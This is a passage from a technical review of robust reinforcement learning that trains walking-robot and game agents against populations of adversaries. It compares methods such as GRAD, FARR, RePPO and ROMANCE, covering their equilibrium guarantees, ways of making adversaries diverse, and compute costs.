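In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO to the walking robots with a method called GRAD. They objected that most existing methods limit the size of each disturbance but let it change freely from one step to the next. A simulated wind can then blow hard from the southeast at one moment and from the northwest at the next, whereas real disturbances tend to last. An agent trained against such a wind may also become too cautious.

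Write pₜ for the disturbance at step t, which the adversary adds either to the agent's action or to its observation of the state. A temporally coupled disturbance has to satisfy two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

ε limits the size of the disturbance, and ε̄ limits how much it can change in one step. Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so the disturbance needs ten steps to go from full strength in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, it has no effect, because two disturbances of size ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

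This limit rules out the rapid gusts that mostly cancel out and leaves the steady pushes that Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents to practise against. But a steady push could still always come from the same side, so the limit doesn't replace a population of adversaries.

Every coupled disturbance is also allowed under the standard rules, so the best standard adversary must do at least as much damage as the best coupled one. But Liang and colleagues found that the second limit can make a learned adversary stronger. Against one older defence, the coupled attack did most damage at ε̄ = 0.02 and less as they loosened the limit. Loosening a limit can't weaken a perfect adversary, so the adversaries with more freedom must have missed attacks that were open to them. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space those adversaries had to search. The "strongest" standard attacks in their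 tests may therefore have done less damage than the true worst case.

### GRAD's training and tests

GRAD follows the four PSRO steps, with adversaries that obey both limits. The limits start at zero and rise to their full values over the first half of training, so early agents can learn to walk before the attacks become strong. All policies train with PPO, and a small recurrent network gives them some memory of earlier time steps. A GRAD agent could therefore detect a steady push and correct for it, which the agents in the 2020 RAP experiments could hardly do. At the end, GRAD returns the equilibrium mixtures over all the agents and all the adversaries.

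Liang and colleagues tested it on Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged robot with many more joints. They froze the finished agents and trained new adversaries against them from scratch. They trained each method with ten random seeds and reported the agent with the median robustness.

In the observation tests, the adversary falsifies the joint angles and velocities that the agent reads. The older defences included PA-ATLA-PPO, which alternates between training an agent and one such adversary, and WocaR-PPO, which estimates the worst case without training an adversary. Under coupled attacks, GRAD's reward was on average 45% higher than the strongest baseline's.

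The tests of attacks on actions included both of Tessler and colleagues' variants as baselines. On Humanoid, GRAD beat the best baseline by 17% under standard attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. It also beat the baselines when random noise replaced up to 20% of the agent's actions, a disturbance it had not been trained on. When one adversary attacked observations and actions together under the coupled limits, GRAD beat the baselines by at least 10% on every robot. Its reward without attacks was similar to theirs.

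In a further observation test, the adversary's limit applied to the average disturbance over the past ten steps. The rewards were:

| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 ± 249 | 2256 ± 332 | 2869 ± 228 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2137 ± 258 | 2619 ± 198 | 3134 ± 251 | 20% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3669 ± 312 | 4228 ± 283 | 4439 ± 287 | 5% |
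| Ant | 2689 ± 189 | 3229 ± 178 | 3617 ± 188 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1573 ± 232 | 2017 ± 213 | 2736 ± 269 | 36% |

GRAD won on all five robots, but its average lead here is about 19%, and its lead on Half-Cheetah is smaller than one standard deviation. As in the ROLAH comparison, the ± figures may come from repeated tests of a single agent, which is how Liang and colleagues calculated them in their main experiments.

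Liang and colleagues also changed the robots' physical properties and compared GRAD with RNAC, a method designed to handle simulator errors. With stiffer joints, GRAD beat the better RNAC version by 14% on Hopper and 2% on Walker2d. When they restricted a motor in Half-Cheetah's back leg, GRAD scored 1369 and the better RNAC version 1143. But GRAD had scored 6047 on the intact robot, so it lost 77% of its reward, and its resistance to learned attacks evidently gave little protection against that fault.

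### How far the GRAD results go

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a task with a finite horizon and a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof resembles the one for double oracle. Until GRAD converges, each round must add at least one new deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many. The proof also requires finitely many states, because otherwise the number of deterministic policies is infinite even with two actions. The robots in the experiments have continuous states and actions, so the result doesn't cover them.

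The guarantee is weak even where it applies, because a task with only 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies. The proof also assumes that every learned best response is close to the true one, which reinforcement learning can't ensure. The case for GRAD therefore depends on its experiments.

GRAD had trained on coupled disturbances and most of the baselines had not, which makes its 40% lead on Humanoid less impressive. Its 17% lead is more impressive because it came in the standard test, where the baselines faced the kind of attack they were built for and GRAD did not. The observation tests included one exception, a version of PA-ATLA-PPO trained with the coupled adversary. It is the most useful baseline because it faces the same kind of disturbance as GRAD but trains with one adversary instead of a population.

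However, GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the easier robots and 20 million on the harder ones, while the PA-ATLA-PPO baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million. Some of the 45% may come from the extra training. Running the single-adversary baseline for as many steps as GRAD would show how much.

None of the comparisons, in the main text or the appendix, includes RAP or any other uniformly sampled population. Liang and colleagues cite RAP but group it with methods that use gradient-based attacks on observations, although its adversaries are learned policies that disturb actions. Their ablations vary the two limits on the disturbance but not the population. So the experiments can't show whether equilibrium weights work better than equal weights on the same frozen adversaries, or whether GRAD works better than training the agent alongside a few adversaries that are also learning.

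GRAD outputs a mixture of agents, so its guarantee applies to the average over the mixture and holds only if the adversary can't tell which policy the robot has drawn. After two rounds of the wind game, the agent chooses between c = −1 and c = +1 by coin toss, and its expected payoff is at worst −2. An adversary that knew the result of the toss could hold it to −4. In that game a third round replaces the mixture with a single safe policy, but in the squared-action game adapted from Tessler and colleagues the agent has to randomize. Liang and colleagues don't say whether their new adversaries attacked the whole mixture or one policy from it, and the answer affects how a designer should interpret the scores.

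### Adversaries that choose the simulator's settings

An adversary in PSRO can be simpler than a neural network. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, the adversary is two numbers that set the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso of Half-Cheetah, Hopper or Walker2d. Depending on the numbers, the forces can cluster near zero, jump between extremes or push steadily in one direction, and some values make walking impossible.

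The FARR method addresses the impossible attacks that distort worst-k selection. The designer picks a reward λ that some policy should be able to reach under any realistic conditions. For every setting the adversary proposes, FARR trains a separate policy on that setting alone. If that policy can't reach λ, the adversary receives a large penalty, so the setting has no weight at equilibrium.

A grid world shows why this helps. The agent searches a small platform for a hidden goal, and the adversary may place the goal in the surrounding lava, where stepping ends the episode with a penalty. Without FARR, the adversary always chose lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once rather than waste time searching, whereas FARR's agent searched the platform. On the three robots, ordinary worst-case training failed for the same reason, while FARR reached good worst-case rewards over the feasible settings.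 Domain randomization was sometimes adequate, for example on Hopper with the highest λ.

FARR adds three random settings per round instead of training its adversaries as best responses, and lets the equilibrium weight them. This works when a setting is only two numbers, but it would miss most attacks if the adversary had many numbers to choose. Training a specialist for each setting also takes a lot of compute. Still, the grid world gives some direct evidence that PSRO works better than simultaneous training. When the agent and the adversary trained together continuously, they cycled between nearly deterministic strategies and never settled, because the equilibrium requires the adversary to randomize over hidden goals.

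*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar approach to plan ranger patrols against poachers in a Ugandan national park. The agent allocates patrols, and the adversary, called nature, sets how attractive each square kilometre is to poachers. Nature tries to maximize the agent's regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible under the same settings. Regret is small when every policy does badly, so this objective does not favour hopeless settings. But nature then has to learn both the settings and the best patrol policy for them.

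Xu and colleagues' method, MIRROR, stops after at most ten rounds. Because learned best responses are unreliable, it also adds policies trained on slightly altered settings. Bad additions do little harm, since the equilibrium can give them zero weight, and the same approach would work for disturbance adversaries. In simulations based on real poaching data, MIRROR had lower maximum regret in every setting than the other methods, including a single-adversary method that also trained on regret. Xu and colleagues could measure regret only over the settings and policies in their table, so the true maximum may be higher.

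They also prove that MIRROR converges to within a margin of error in a finite number of rounds. Unlike GRAD's proposition, this result covers continuous choices, but it assumes that each side's strategy set is closed and bounded, that the reward varies continuously with the strategies, and that the best responses are exact. A similar result might hold for walking robots, but someone would have to show that they meet the conditions, and the best responses would still be approximate.

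### Noisy gradients

PSRO stores a mixed strategy as a list of frozen networks with a probability for each. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, tried to get the benefit of a mixed strategy without the list. Their method has one agent and one adversary, and adds random noise to every update of the weights:

θ ← θ + η·∇J + √(2η)·σ·ξ

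Here ∇J is the usual gradient of the agent's reward, η is the step size, σ sets the amount of noise, and ξ is drawn anew from a normal distribution at each step. The adversary's update is the same with the sign of the gradient reversed. Against a fixed opponent, weights that follow this rule keep moving but spend most of their time where the reward is high, so their successive values are in effect samples from a distribution over policies. Each player therefore faces a changing sample of the other's strategies.

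Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy game in which the agent picks θ, the adversary picks φ, and the reward is θ²φ² − θφ. If training reaches θ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the reward is −0.25 and both gradients are zero. Ordinary training stops there, although the agent could earn 0 by switching to θ = 0. If the agent moves slightly, the adversary adjusts and the pair ends up in a similar position. This is another local trap that lets an agent overfit to a single adversary.

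They prove that their noisy updates move away from such a point on average, but the guaranteed movement is tiny. With a step size of 0.01, their formula implies that the product θφ falls from 0.5 by about 0.000006 after two updates. In their simulations, the noisy method eventually escaped, while ordinary gradient training did not.

They then trained MuJoCo robots with Tessler and colleagues' blended action noise at a strength of 0.1. The noisy method generalized better than existing methods when test conditions differed from training. It also returns a single policy, which is easier to use than PSRO's mixture, but it does not keep old adversaries for the agent to train against.

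The reason for the gain is less clear. Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained agents using noisy updates and no adversary, and those agents did about as well as, or better than, agents trained against an adversary with ordinary updates. The noise alone may therefore make policies more robust, so the robot results are only weak evidence that sampling a mixture of adversaries helped.

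## Making the adversaries behave differently from one another

A population can help the agent only if its members attack in different ways, since ten copies of one adversary add no variety. RAP and ROLAH leave it to chance whether their adversaries differ. Several other methods deliberately train policies to behave differently, but researchers have mostly tested them on problems other than disturbances.

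### Whether random starts are enough

Vinitsky and colleagues did not add an explicit diversity term to RAP because they found random starting weights and noisy gradient estimates sufficient for their purpose, which was to train a robust agent. Their evidence is the agent's reward in seed swaps and on robots with altered mass and friction. The main text includes no measurement of how much the adversaries within a population differed.

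In the seed swaps, adversaries from separate runs affected the same agent very differently. This doesn't show that members of a population will differ, because they all train against the same agent, while each of these adversaries had trained against its own. In runs with three adversaries, each cell of the matrix is an average over the three, so it can't show whether they were copies of one another.

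There is more direct evidence on random starts from ordinary walking policies. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train groups of 32 policies that differed only in their random seeds. They described each policy's behavior by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and counted distinct behaviors with a measure called the Vendi score. For n policies with behavior descriptions b₁, …, bₙ, the calculation starts with the similarity of each pair:

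Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how far apart two behaviors must be to count as different. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of the matrix G/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). It equals 1 when all the policies behave identically and approaches n when they are all far apart. If we describe each adversary in the wind game by its wind and use the same σ² of 0.5, three winds at +1 score 1, while two at +1 and one at −1 score 1.89.

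The groups of 32 walking policies scored between 1.04 and 1.28, depending on the robot. Different seeds had produced hardly more than one gait.

These policies had no opponent, so the result doesn't apply directly to RAP's adversaries, which face an agent that adapts. In the wind game, that pressure could split the population, though not reliably. If random starts do as little to diversify adversaries as they did for these walkers, RAP's diversity depends almost entirely on this pressure. Vinitsky and colleagues published their trained policies, so someone could compute a diversity score for the 2020 adversaries.

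### Repulsion between policies

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, added a term that pushes similar policies apart. They trained 10 or 15 policies, which they call particles, to choose the simulator's settings for each rollout. The particles don't apply forces to the robot. Their weights φᵢ follow a rule called Stein variational policy gradient:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ)·∇J(φⱼ) + α·∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

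N is the number of particles, ε is the step size, J(φⱼ) is particle j's expected reward, and both gradients are with respect to φⱼ. The kernel k measures how similar two particles are, falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The ∇J term moves a particle towards higher reward, using the gradients of similar particles as well as its own. The ∇k term pushes the particle away from similar ones. The coefficient α sets the strength of this push and was 10 in the experiments.

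For example, suppose the rule is applied to two winds that start at 0.5 and 0.6 against an agent that makes no correction, with k = exp(−d²), where d is the gap between the winds. Without repulsion, both winds rise to +1. With α = 10, the stronger wind at first rises about 20 times as fast as the weaker one. As the gap widens, the weaker wind soon starts to fall and ends at −1. If both winds start at exactly 0.5, the repulsion is zero and they stay together, so the method still needs random starts.

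Pushing the adversaries' weights apart doesn't guarantee that they behave differently. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. Two adversaries can therefore be far apart in weights and still attack identically.

Mehta and colleagues also give their particles an unusual reward, which is higher when a learned classifier can distinguish rollouts in the altered simulator from rollouts in the normal one. This trains the particles to find settings that change how the agent behaves, whether or not the agent's reward falls.

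The agents trained this way generalized better than those trained with uniform domain randomization. In a simulated moon landing, they handled weak engines that the uniformly trained agents could not. In a puck-pushing task with an arm, they did better in all but one test region. On two real robot arms, they performed at least as well and more consistently.

Mehta and colleagues ran no version with α = 0 or with a single particle, so their results don't isolate the effect of the repulsion. The gain could come entirely from practising more on difficult settings. Their method also runs the agent in the normal simulator alongside every altered rollout, and the one-million-step training limit doesn't count those extra rollouts. In one early experiment, the range of engine strengths included values too weak for any safe landing. The particles clustered around those values despite the repulsion,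 and the agent learned degenerate behavior.

Hedayatian and colleagues' method, RePPO, repels behaviors instead of weights. Its objective for a population is

Σ fᵢ − Σ over pairs i < j of √(fᵢ fⱼ)·exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where fᵢ is policy i's expected reward, bᵢ describes its behavior, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. The penalty is largest when two successful policies behave alike. Hedayatian and colleagues proved that the gradient of this objective is an ordinary policy gradient with an altered reward, which pays each policy for moving away from similar ones. The exact version can also pay a policy to do its task badly, to reduce an overlap. On Humanoid this made training collapse in every run, so RePPO keeps full weight on the task and caps the repulsion.

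They compared RePPO with the independently trained groups, using the same 2.05 billion environment steps for each:

| Robot | Vendi score, independent | Vendi score, RePPO | Mean reward, independent | Mean reward, RePPO | Best reward, independent | Best reward, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 1.82 | 3683 | 3011 | 4339 | 4090 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1.04 | 6.02 | 9125 | 4419 | 10185 | 9536 |
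| Humanoid | 1.28 | 6.38 | 6744 | 6130 | 8601 | 8190 |
| Walker2d | 1.15 | 4.59 | 6191 | 4035 | 7624 | 7764 |

(The figures are averages over five runs. The Vendi scores and mean rewards leave out policies that did very badly.)

Repulsion clearly produced more gaits but lowered the mean reward by 9% to 52%. The best policy in each group lost little or no reward. If the same pattern held for adversaries, repulsion would leave the strongest attack nearly intact and weaken the average one. The weaker average would affect RAP because it samples all its adversaries equally. Worst-k selection would mostly exclude the weaker adversaries, but that would also remove much of the added variety.

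Repulsion can also lead to better policies. In the video game Seaquest, the independently trained policies all patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies towards the surface, and in four of five runs its best policy played there and outscored every independently trained one. Repulsion might also lead to stronger attacks in an adversary population, which would support Vinitsky and colleagues' idea that populations help by making a strong adversary more likely.

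### Different settings, mutation and selection

Shen and How warned in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) that ordinary training against several opponents has no mechanism to stop them from becoming nearly the same. To prevent this, they gave each of four opponents its own discount factor, between 0.9 and 0.9995, so that the opponents ranged from short-sighted to far-sighted. A reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value with a factor of 0.9 and 99.5% with 0.9995. An evolutionary algorithm also made mutated copies of the opponents, and the copies' games went into the shared training data.

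Shen and How then search for the best set of opponents to train against. Each step of the search removes an opponent at random, adds one back, or swaps two. To judge the change, they freeze the agent, train a new opponent against it, and compute

ρ = −r_agent + 0.1·r_opponent + K

where the two r terms are the rewards after that training and K is the number of opponents in the set. Lower is better. The search always accepts a change that lowers ρ, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). This is simulated annealing, in which the temperature T starts high and gradually falls. At the starting temperature of 30, the search accepts a change that raises ρ by 3 about 90% of the time. At the final temperature of 0.2, it almost never does.

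The formula doesn't measure diversity, but it still discourages redundant adversaries. Each one adds 1 to K without making the agent more robust, so the search tends to drop it.

Shen and How tested this on a game in which an officer must work out whether a disguised figure is an ally or an enemy before tagging it. Against a newly trained opponent, the full method scored −14.4. It scored −15.6 without the annealing and −16.5 without the annealing or the evolutionary part, with the same computing budget. The total gain of 2.1 points is small in a game where a correct tag earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, and they report only averages. They also describe the version without either part inconsistently, as a fixed, randomly chosen set of opponents in one place and as a single opponent in another, so the 2.1 points may not be a gain over an undiversified population.

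*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROMANCE, a method that the paper applies to teams of agents in the battle game StarCraft. ROMANCE trains a team against attackers that override its members' actions. An attacker may do this only a limited number of times per episode (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). ROMANCE keeps a large set of attackers, selects some for both strength and variety, and alternates between training the team and evolving the attackers.

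The attackers' objective combines damage to the team with a diversity term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, write the same term out as

E over states s of [ (1/n) Σᵢ KL(πᵢ(·|s) ‖ π̄(·|s)) ]

where πᵢ(·|s) gives policy i's action probabilities in state s, π̄ is the average of all n policies, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term is zero if all the attackers act alike. For two winds at +1 and one at −1, it is about 0.64, which is the logarithm of the Vendi score of 1.89.

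Yuan, Zhang and colleagues describe ROMANCE as comparable to or better than other methods in robustness and generalization, but comparing whole methods can't isolate the effect of the diversity term. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) still used ROMANCE as a baseline.

Training against varied attacks of one type may not protect a team against another type. Lee and colleagues note that earlier attackers, including ROMANCE's, hit one team member at a time, and the rest of the team can learn to help the victim. The attack Lee and colleagues designed hits one member and then the members that come to help, and existing robust training methods were highly vulnerable to it.

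A designer can instead assign each attacker a different role. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes testing driving software with five attackers that have fixed specialties: perception, failsafes, planning, control, and chains of several attacks. For a humanoid robot, a coordinating program proposes five new roles before each round and looks for other directions when the old ones stop working. Disturbance training could easily copy this by having one adversary disturb the robot's foot and another its torso, but the designer would again have to guess the weak spots, as Pinto and colleagues did in 2017.

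### Measuring how different the adversaries are

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares actions in the same state. It works well for discrete choices such as StarCraft commands, but it ignores how far apart two actions are, so deterministic winds of 0.90 and 0.91 count as completely different, just like winds of +1 and −1. It also counts differences in states where the adversary's action hardly matters.

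Comparing adversaries by their effect on the agent avoids some of these problems. A north wind pushes the robot south and a south wind pushes it north, so the robot visits different states under each. A research summary on AlphaGalileo describes a December 2024 follow-up to ROMANCE, on attacks against communication, in which a network learns to encode the attacked team's trajectories. Attackers then count as similar if they make the team behave similarly.

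Another approach uses a grid of behavior types. The designer chooses a few features, such as the average direction of the push and the body part it hits, and divides each into intervals. MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm, keeps the best policy found in each cell. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Four features with ten intervals each give 10,000 cells.

Filling many cells doesn't ensure useful variety either. On Ant, Hedayatian and colleagues found that many policies from grid-based methods stood almost still and landed in separate cells only because they held different legs off the ground. RePPO has a similar weakness, because it diversifies whatever the designer measures. When they applied it to language models solving mathematics problems, the models' solutions came to differ mostly in presentation and much less in strategy.

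Grids have another problem when there is an opponent. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that a policy's behavior then depends on its opponent as well. The same adversary could fall into one cell against a cautious gait and another against a fast one.

### Different attacks on the same weakness

An agent needs to practise against adversaries that expose different weaknesses, and adversaries can look very different while exploiting the same one. Suppose four adversaries attack Hopper. One lifts the body as it lands, one drags the foot forwards, one drags it backwards, and one tips the torso in mid-air. The rewards in this table are invented:

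| Gait | Lifts body | Drags foot forwards | Drags foot backwards | Tips torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 700 | 750 | 900 |
| Firm landing | 2600 | 2500 | 2550 | 850 |
| Steady torso | 850 | 750 | 800 | 2500 |

Three of the four adversaries, those that lift the body or drag the foot, make the foot slip, and a firmer landing defeats all three. The four therefore exploit only two weaknesses, although a comparison of actions would count four types of attack because the pushes differ in place and direction. Under uniform sampling, three quarters of the agent's rollouts would go to the slipping foot.

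A cross-play table like this one, with agents as rows and adversaries as columns, can detect the overlap, since scores rise and fall together in the columns of adversaries that exploit the same weakness. This works only if the agents differ. In the ordinary gait's row alone, all four adversaries look about equally harmful. Earlier checkpoints of the agent, or agents trained from other seeds, could provide more rows.

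Yuan, Li and colleagues proved a result for teammates that helps explain why rewards are a useful signal. If two teammates behave nearly alike, an agent earns nearly the same reward with either, so a large gap in reward implies that they behave differently. Policies that behave differently can still lead to similar rewards, as the three adversaries that attack the foot's grip illustrate. The theorem's definition of "nearly alike" is strict because it multiplies the differences in action probabilities over a whole episode. A difference of 0.1% per step grows to a factor of about 2.7 over 1,000 steps, so two policies with a large gap in reward may differ only slightly at each step.

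The result also helps explain why double oracle and PSRO find new attacks without a diversity term. If the agent resists every earlier adversary, one that still does serious damage must behave differently from all of them. But if the agent has forgotten an old defense, a copy of the old attack will work again. Yuan, Li and colleagues combined both ideas. They thought the Jensen–Shannon term alone could let later generations of teammates repeat earlier behavior, so they also rewarded teammates that the current agent worked badly with. In cooperative tasks without adversaries, agents trained this way did nearly 20% better on average than those from earlier methods.

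Whether two attacks exploit the same weakness depends partly on the agent. Most of the attacks on KataGo were versions of one trick, but a defence against one version could fail against another, so training against each version still had some value. Researchers can test for a shared weakness by training the agent against one adversary and checking whether the others stop working.

### Choosing opponents by results

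Anne and colleagues tested whether it's better to choose varied opponents by appearance or by results. Their algorithm evolves two sides in turn, and each generation trains against a fixed selection of opponents from the one before. They compared four ways of making that selection:

- Behavior takes one picture of each match, converts it into numbers with an image model, groups similar pictures, and keeps the best policy from each group.
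- Ranking runs a tournament and records, for each policy, the order of its opponents from easiest to hardest. It groups policies with similar orders and keeps the best from each group.
- Pareto uses the same tournament but favours policies that no other policy matches or beats against every opponent.
- Random picks policies at random.

In the invented Hopper table, the gaits rank in the same order under all three attacks on the foot's grip, so Ranking would put those attacks in one group.

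Anne and colleagues then played the final policies from all four methods against one another. The table gives the win rate of each method's best policy:

| Game and side | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8% | 59.9% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Pong, right | 64.1% | 61.7% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Mouse | 87.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
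| Pursuers | 48.0% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Evaders | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% |

Choosing opponents by appearance was no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by tournament results helped every side, most of all the cat. The tournaments require many extra matches, so the budgets were not quite equal.

The results on diversity itself are mixed, and the better players did not always come from the more varied population. Anne and colleagues measured how many kinds of challenge each method's population covered, again using the orders of opponents. For the mouse, Ranking covered 62% and Behavior 47%, but for the left side in Pong, Ranking covered 40% and Behavior 54%.

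Another of their measures, the size of the smallest group of opponents that together beat every member of the population, would suit disturbance adversaries well. If a reward above 2,000 counts as a win for the agent, the smallest such group in the Hopper table has two members, the gait with a firm landing and the one with a steady torso. In their games, the size was typically only one to three, even for whole populations that the algorithm had selected for variety. For instance, a single mouse could typically escape every cat that the Behavior method produced.

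### Low scores that come from sabotage

Low cross-play scores can be misleading evidence of different strategies when a method trains policies to make those scores low. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines one such method, adversarial diversity, which trains policies to do well with their own partner and badly with everyone else's. In a small kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, these policies scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. They scored low with others because they had learned to recognize an unfamiliar partner and stand in front of the plate dispenser so that no dish could be finished.

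Rational policy gradient prevents this by requiring every policy to be a best response to some possible partner. Each policy trains only to maximize its own reward, alongside a temporary partner called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to influence that training so that the finished policies differ. In the same kitchen, policies trained this way scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little variation in strategy.

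The method can't improve RAP, because in a zero-sum game the adversary gains by harming the agent. An adversary that does the most damage is already a best response, and Lauffer and colleagues note that their adversarial training method is then identical to the ordinary one. The closest equivalent of sabotage in disturbance training is an impossible attack that reduces every agent's reward to zero. It would look like a new type of adversary in a cross-play table, but the agent could learn nothing from it. FARR's penalty is meant to discourage such attacks.

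Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on diversity alone. In a coin-collecting game, they tested trained agents against a new adversary that looked for situations where the agent did much worse than it could have. Agents from a diverse population of two scored 0.25, little better than the 0.16 of agents trained by ordinary self-play. Agents trained directly against adversaries, using two versions of their method, scored 0.72 and 0.84.

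### What has faced disturbance adversaries

RAP's adversaries disturbed walking robots but had no explicit diversity term, while the methods with such a term did not use adversaries to disturb walking robots. ROMANCE comes closest because its attackers change actions, but those actions are discrete commands to StarCraft units. Active Domain Randomization varies the simulator's settings, and RePPO trains walking robots without adversaries. Shen and How, Anne and colleagues, and Lauffer and colleagues all used games. None of these experiments measures how much a diversity term would add to a population of force or action-noise adversaries.

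The missing experiment is fairly simple. One could train RAP on Hopper with and without repulsion, using the same total number of environment steps and describing each adversary by its average push on each motor. The results should include the Vendi score, a cross-play table against several agents, and each finished agent's reward against a fresh adversary. If repulsion raised the Vendi score but not that reward, the adversaries would probably be finding new ways to exploit the same few weaknesses, or giving up attack strength for variety. The cross-play table would help distinguish these two explanations.

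## How many adversaries to train, and what they cost

Every adversary learns from simulated experience, so the size of a population depends partly on how much experience can be simulated. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of experience fixed, which left less for each adversary as the population grew. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave gave every adversary as much training as the agent, so a population of 80 required 81 times as much training as the agent alone. These two approaches lead to different answers about how many adversaries are worth having.

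### What an extra adversary adds to the bill

Training has several resource requirements, and an extra adversary may raise one without raising the others. Environment steps generate experience, and gradient updates use it to change the network weights. Memory holds the networks and the recorded rollouts. Evaluation rollouts rank adversaries, fill payoff tables or test the finished agent, but they don't train any network. Tuning learning rates and similar settings requires repeating whole training runs.

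In RAP, population size does not affect the number of environment steps or the amount of data in the gradient updates, because each rollout uses only one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues add that the software can batch the adversaries' calculations, so a population takes no longer to run than a single adversary. They give no timings, but they list the same number of hours for every population size in their main experiments.

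Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven adversaries because their machines ran out of memory. A network with 130,000 weights, the size used in the ROLAH experiments, takes up about half a megabyte, so the weights alone can't have filled the memory. The training software probably kept a copy of every network for each process that ran a simulation, along with the optimizer's data and the rollouts. If so, the limit came more from the software and machines of 2020 than from the method.

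The main RAP experiments covered five training methods on three robots. For each of the 15 combinations, Vinitsky and colleagues rented two 36-processor machines for 20 hours, using 8 hours to tune settings and 12 to train the ten final seeds. The total was 600 machine-hours, or about 22,000 processor-hours, and cost about $180. Tuning accounted for 40% of the total. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, they tried six combinations of settings for each method, so each column in their results took 16 full training runs, or 1.12 billion environment steps. These figures exclude the extra population sizes they tried on Hopper.

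### Sharing a fixed number of steps

RAP's total was always 70 million environment steps, so the share for each adversary shrinks quickly:

| Adversaries | Steps for each, whole run | Full-length rollouts for each, per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 million | 100 |
| 3 | 23.3 million | 33 |
| 5 | 14 million | 20 |
| 11 | 6.4 million | 9 |

Vinitsky and colleagues expected a larger population to cover more kinds of disturbance, but with diminishing returns. They also expected adversaries with small batches to stay under-trained and the agent to learn to exploit their mistakes. They tested this only on Hopper, with ten seeds for each population size. Average holdout reward rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. They suggested that smaller batches caused the decline but said they had not shown it.

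Hopper agents had the highest average score on the holdout tests with three adversaries, but with five they averaged only 2% less, a small gap given how widely the scores varied. On Half-Cheetah, five adversaries beat three by 6%, and the experiments there didn't test more than five. Three is therefore a reasonable starting point for Hopper on this budget, but there is little reason to expect it to be best elsewhere.

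Sharing a fixed total of training among more adversaries is still a plausible reason for the decline. Kuutti and colleagues suspected the same cause when their driving policy performed worse with 50 adversaries than with 25. But this sharing changes several things at once. With eleven adversaries instead of three, each one trains for less time and updates its weights from fewer rollouts, and the agent meets each attack less often.

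An experiment could separate these effects from the number of adversaries by training each of ten adversaries for 23.3 million steps, as many as each of three received, for a total of 233 million. The agent would then train for longer too, so a second group with three adversaries would also need 233 million steps in total. Based on the machine-hours above, running ten seeds of both conditions would have cost about $50 in 2020, without new tuning.

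### A full budget for every opponent

Population-based reinforcement learning (PBRL), the method that Czempin and Gleave used, avoids sharing altogether. It starts n opponents from different random seeds and alternates between two phases. In one phase, each opponent trains against the frozen agent. In the other, the agent trains against all the frozen opponents. By the end, the agent and every opponent have had the same number of steps, so

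total steps = (n + 1) × the agent's steps

If an agent trains for 25 million steps, training 80 adversaries brings the total to about 2 billion steps. The adversaries can train in parallel on separate machines, which reduces training time but not the total computation.

Czempin and Gleave tested PBRL on two-player games. For each population size, they trained five agents, froze them, and trained three new adversaries against each. The new adversaries trained for up to 50 million steps, twice as many as the agent. For comparison, they attacked self-play agents in the same way.

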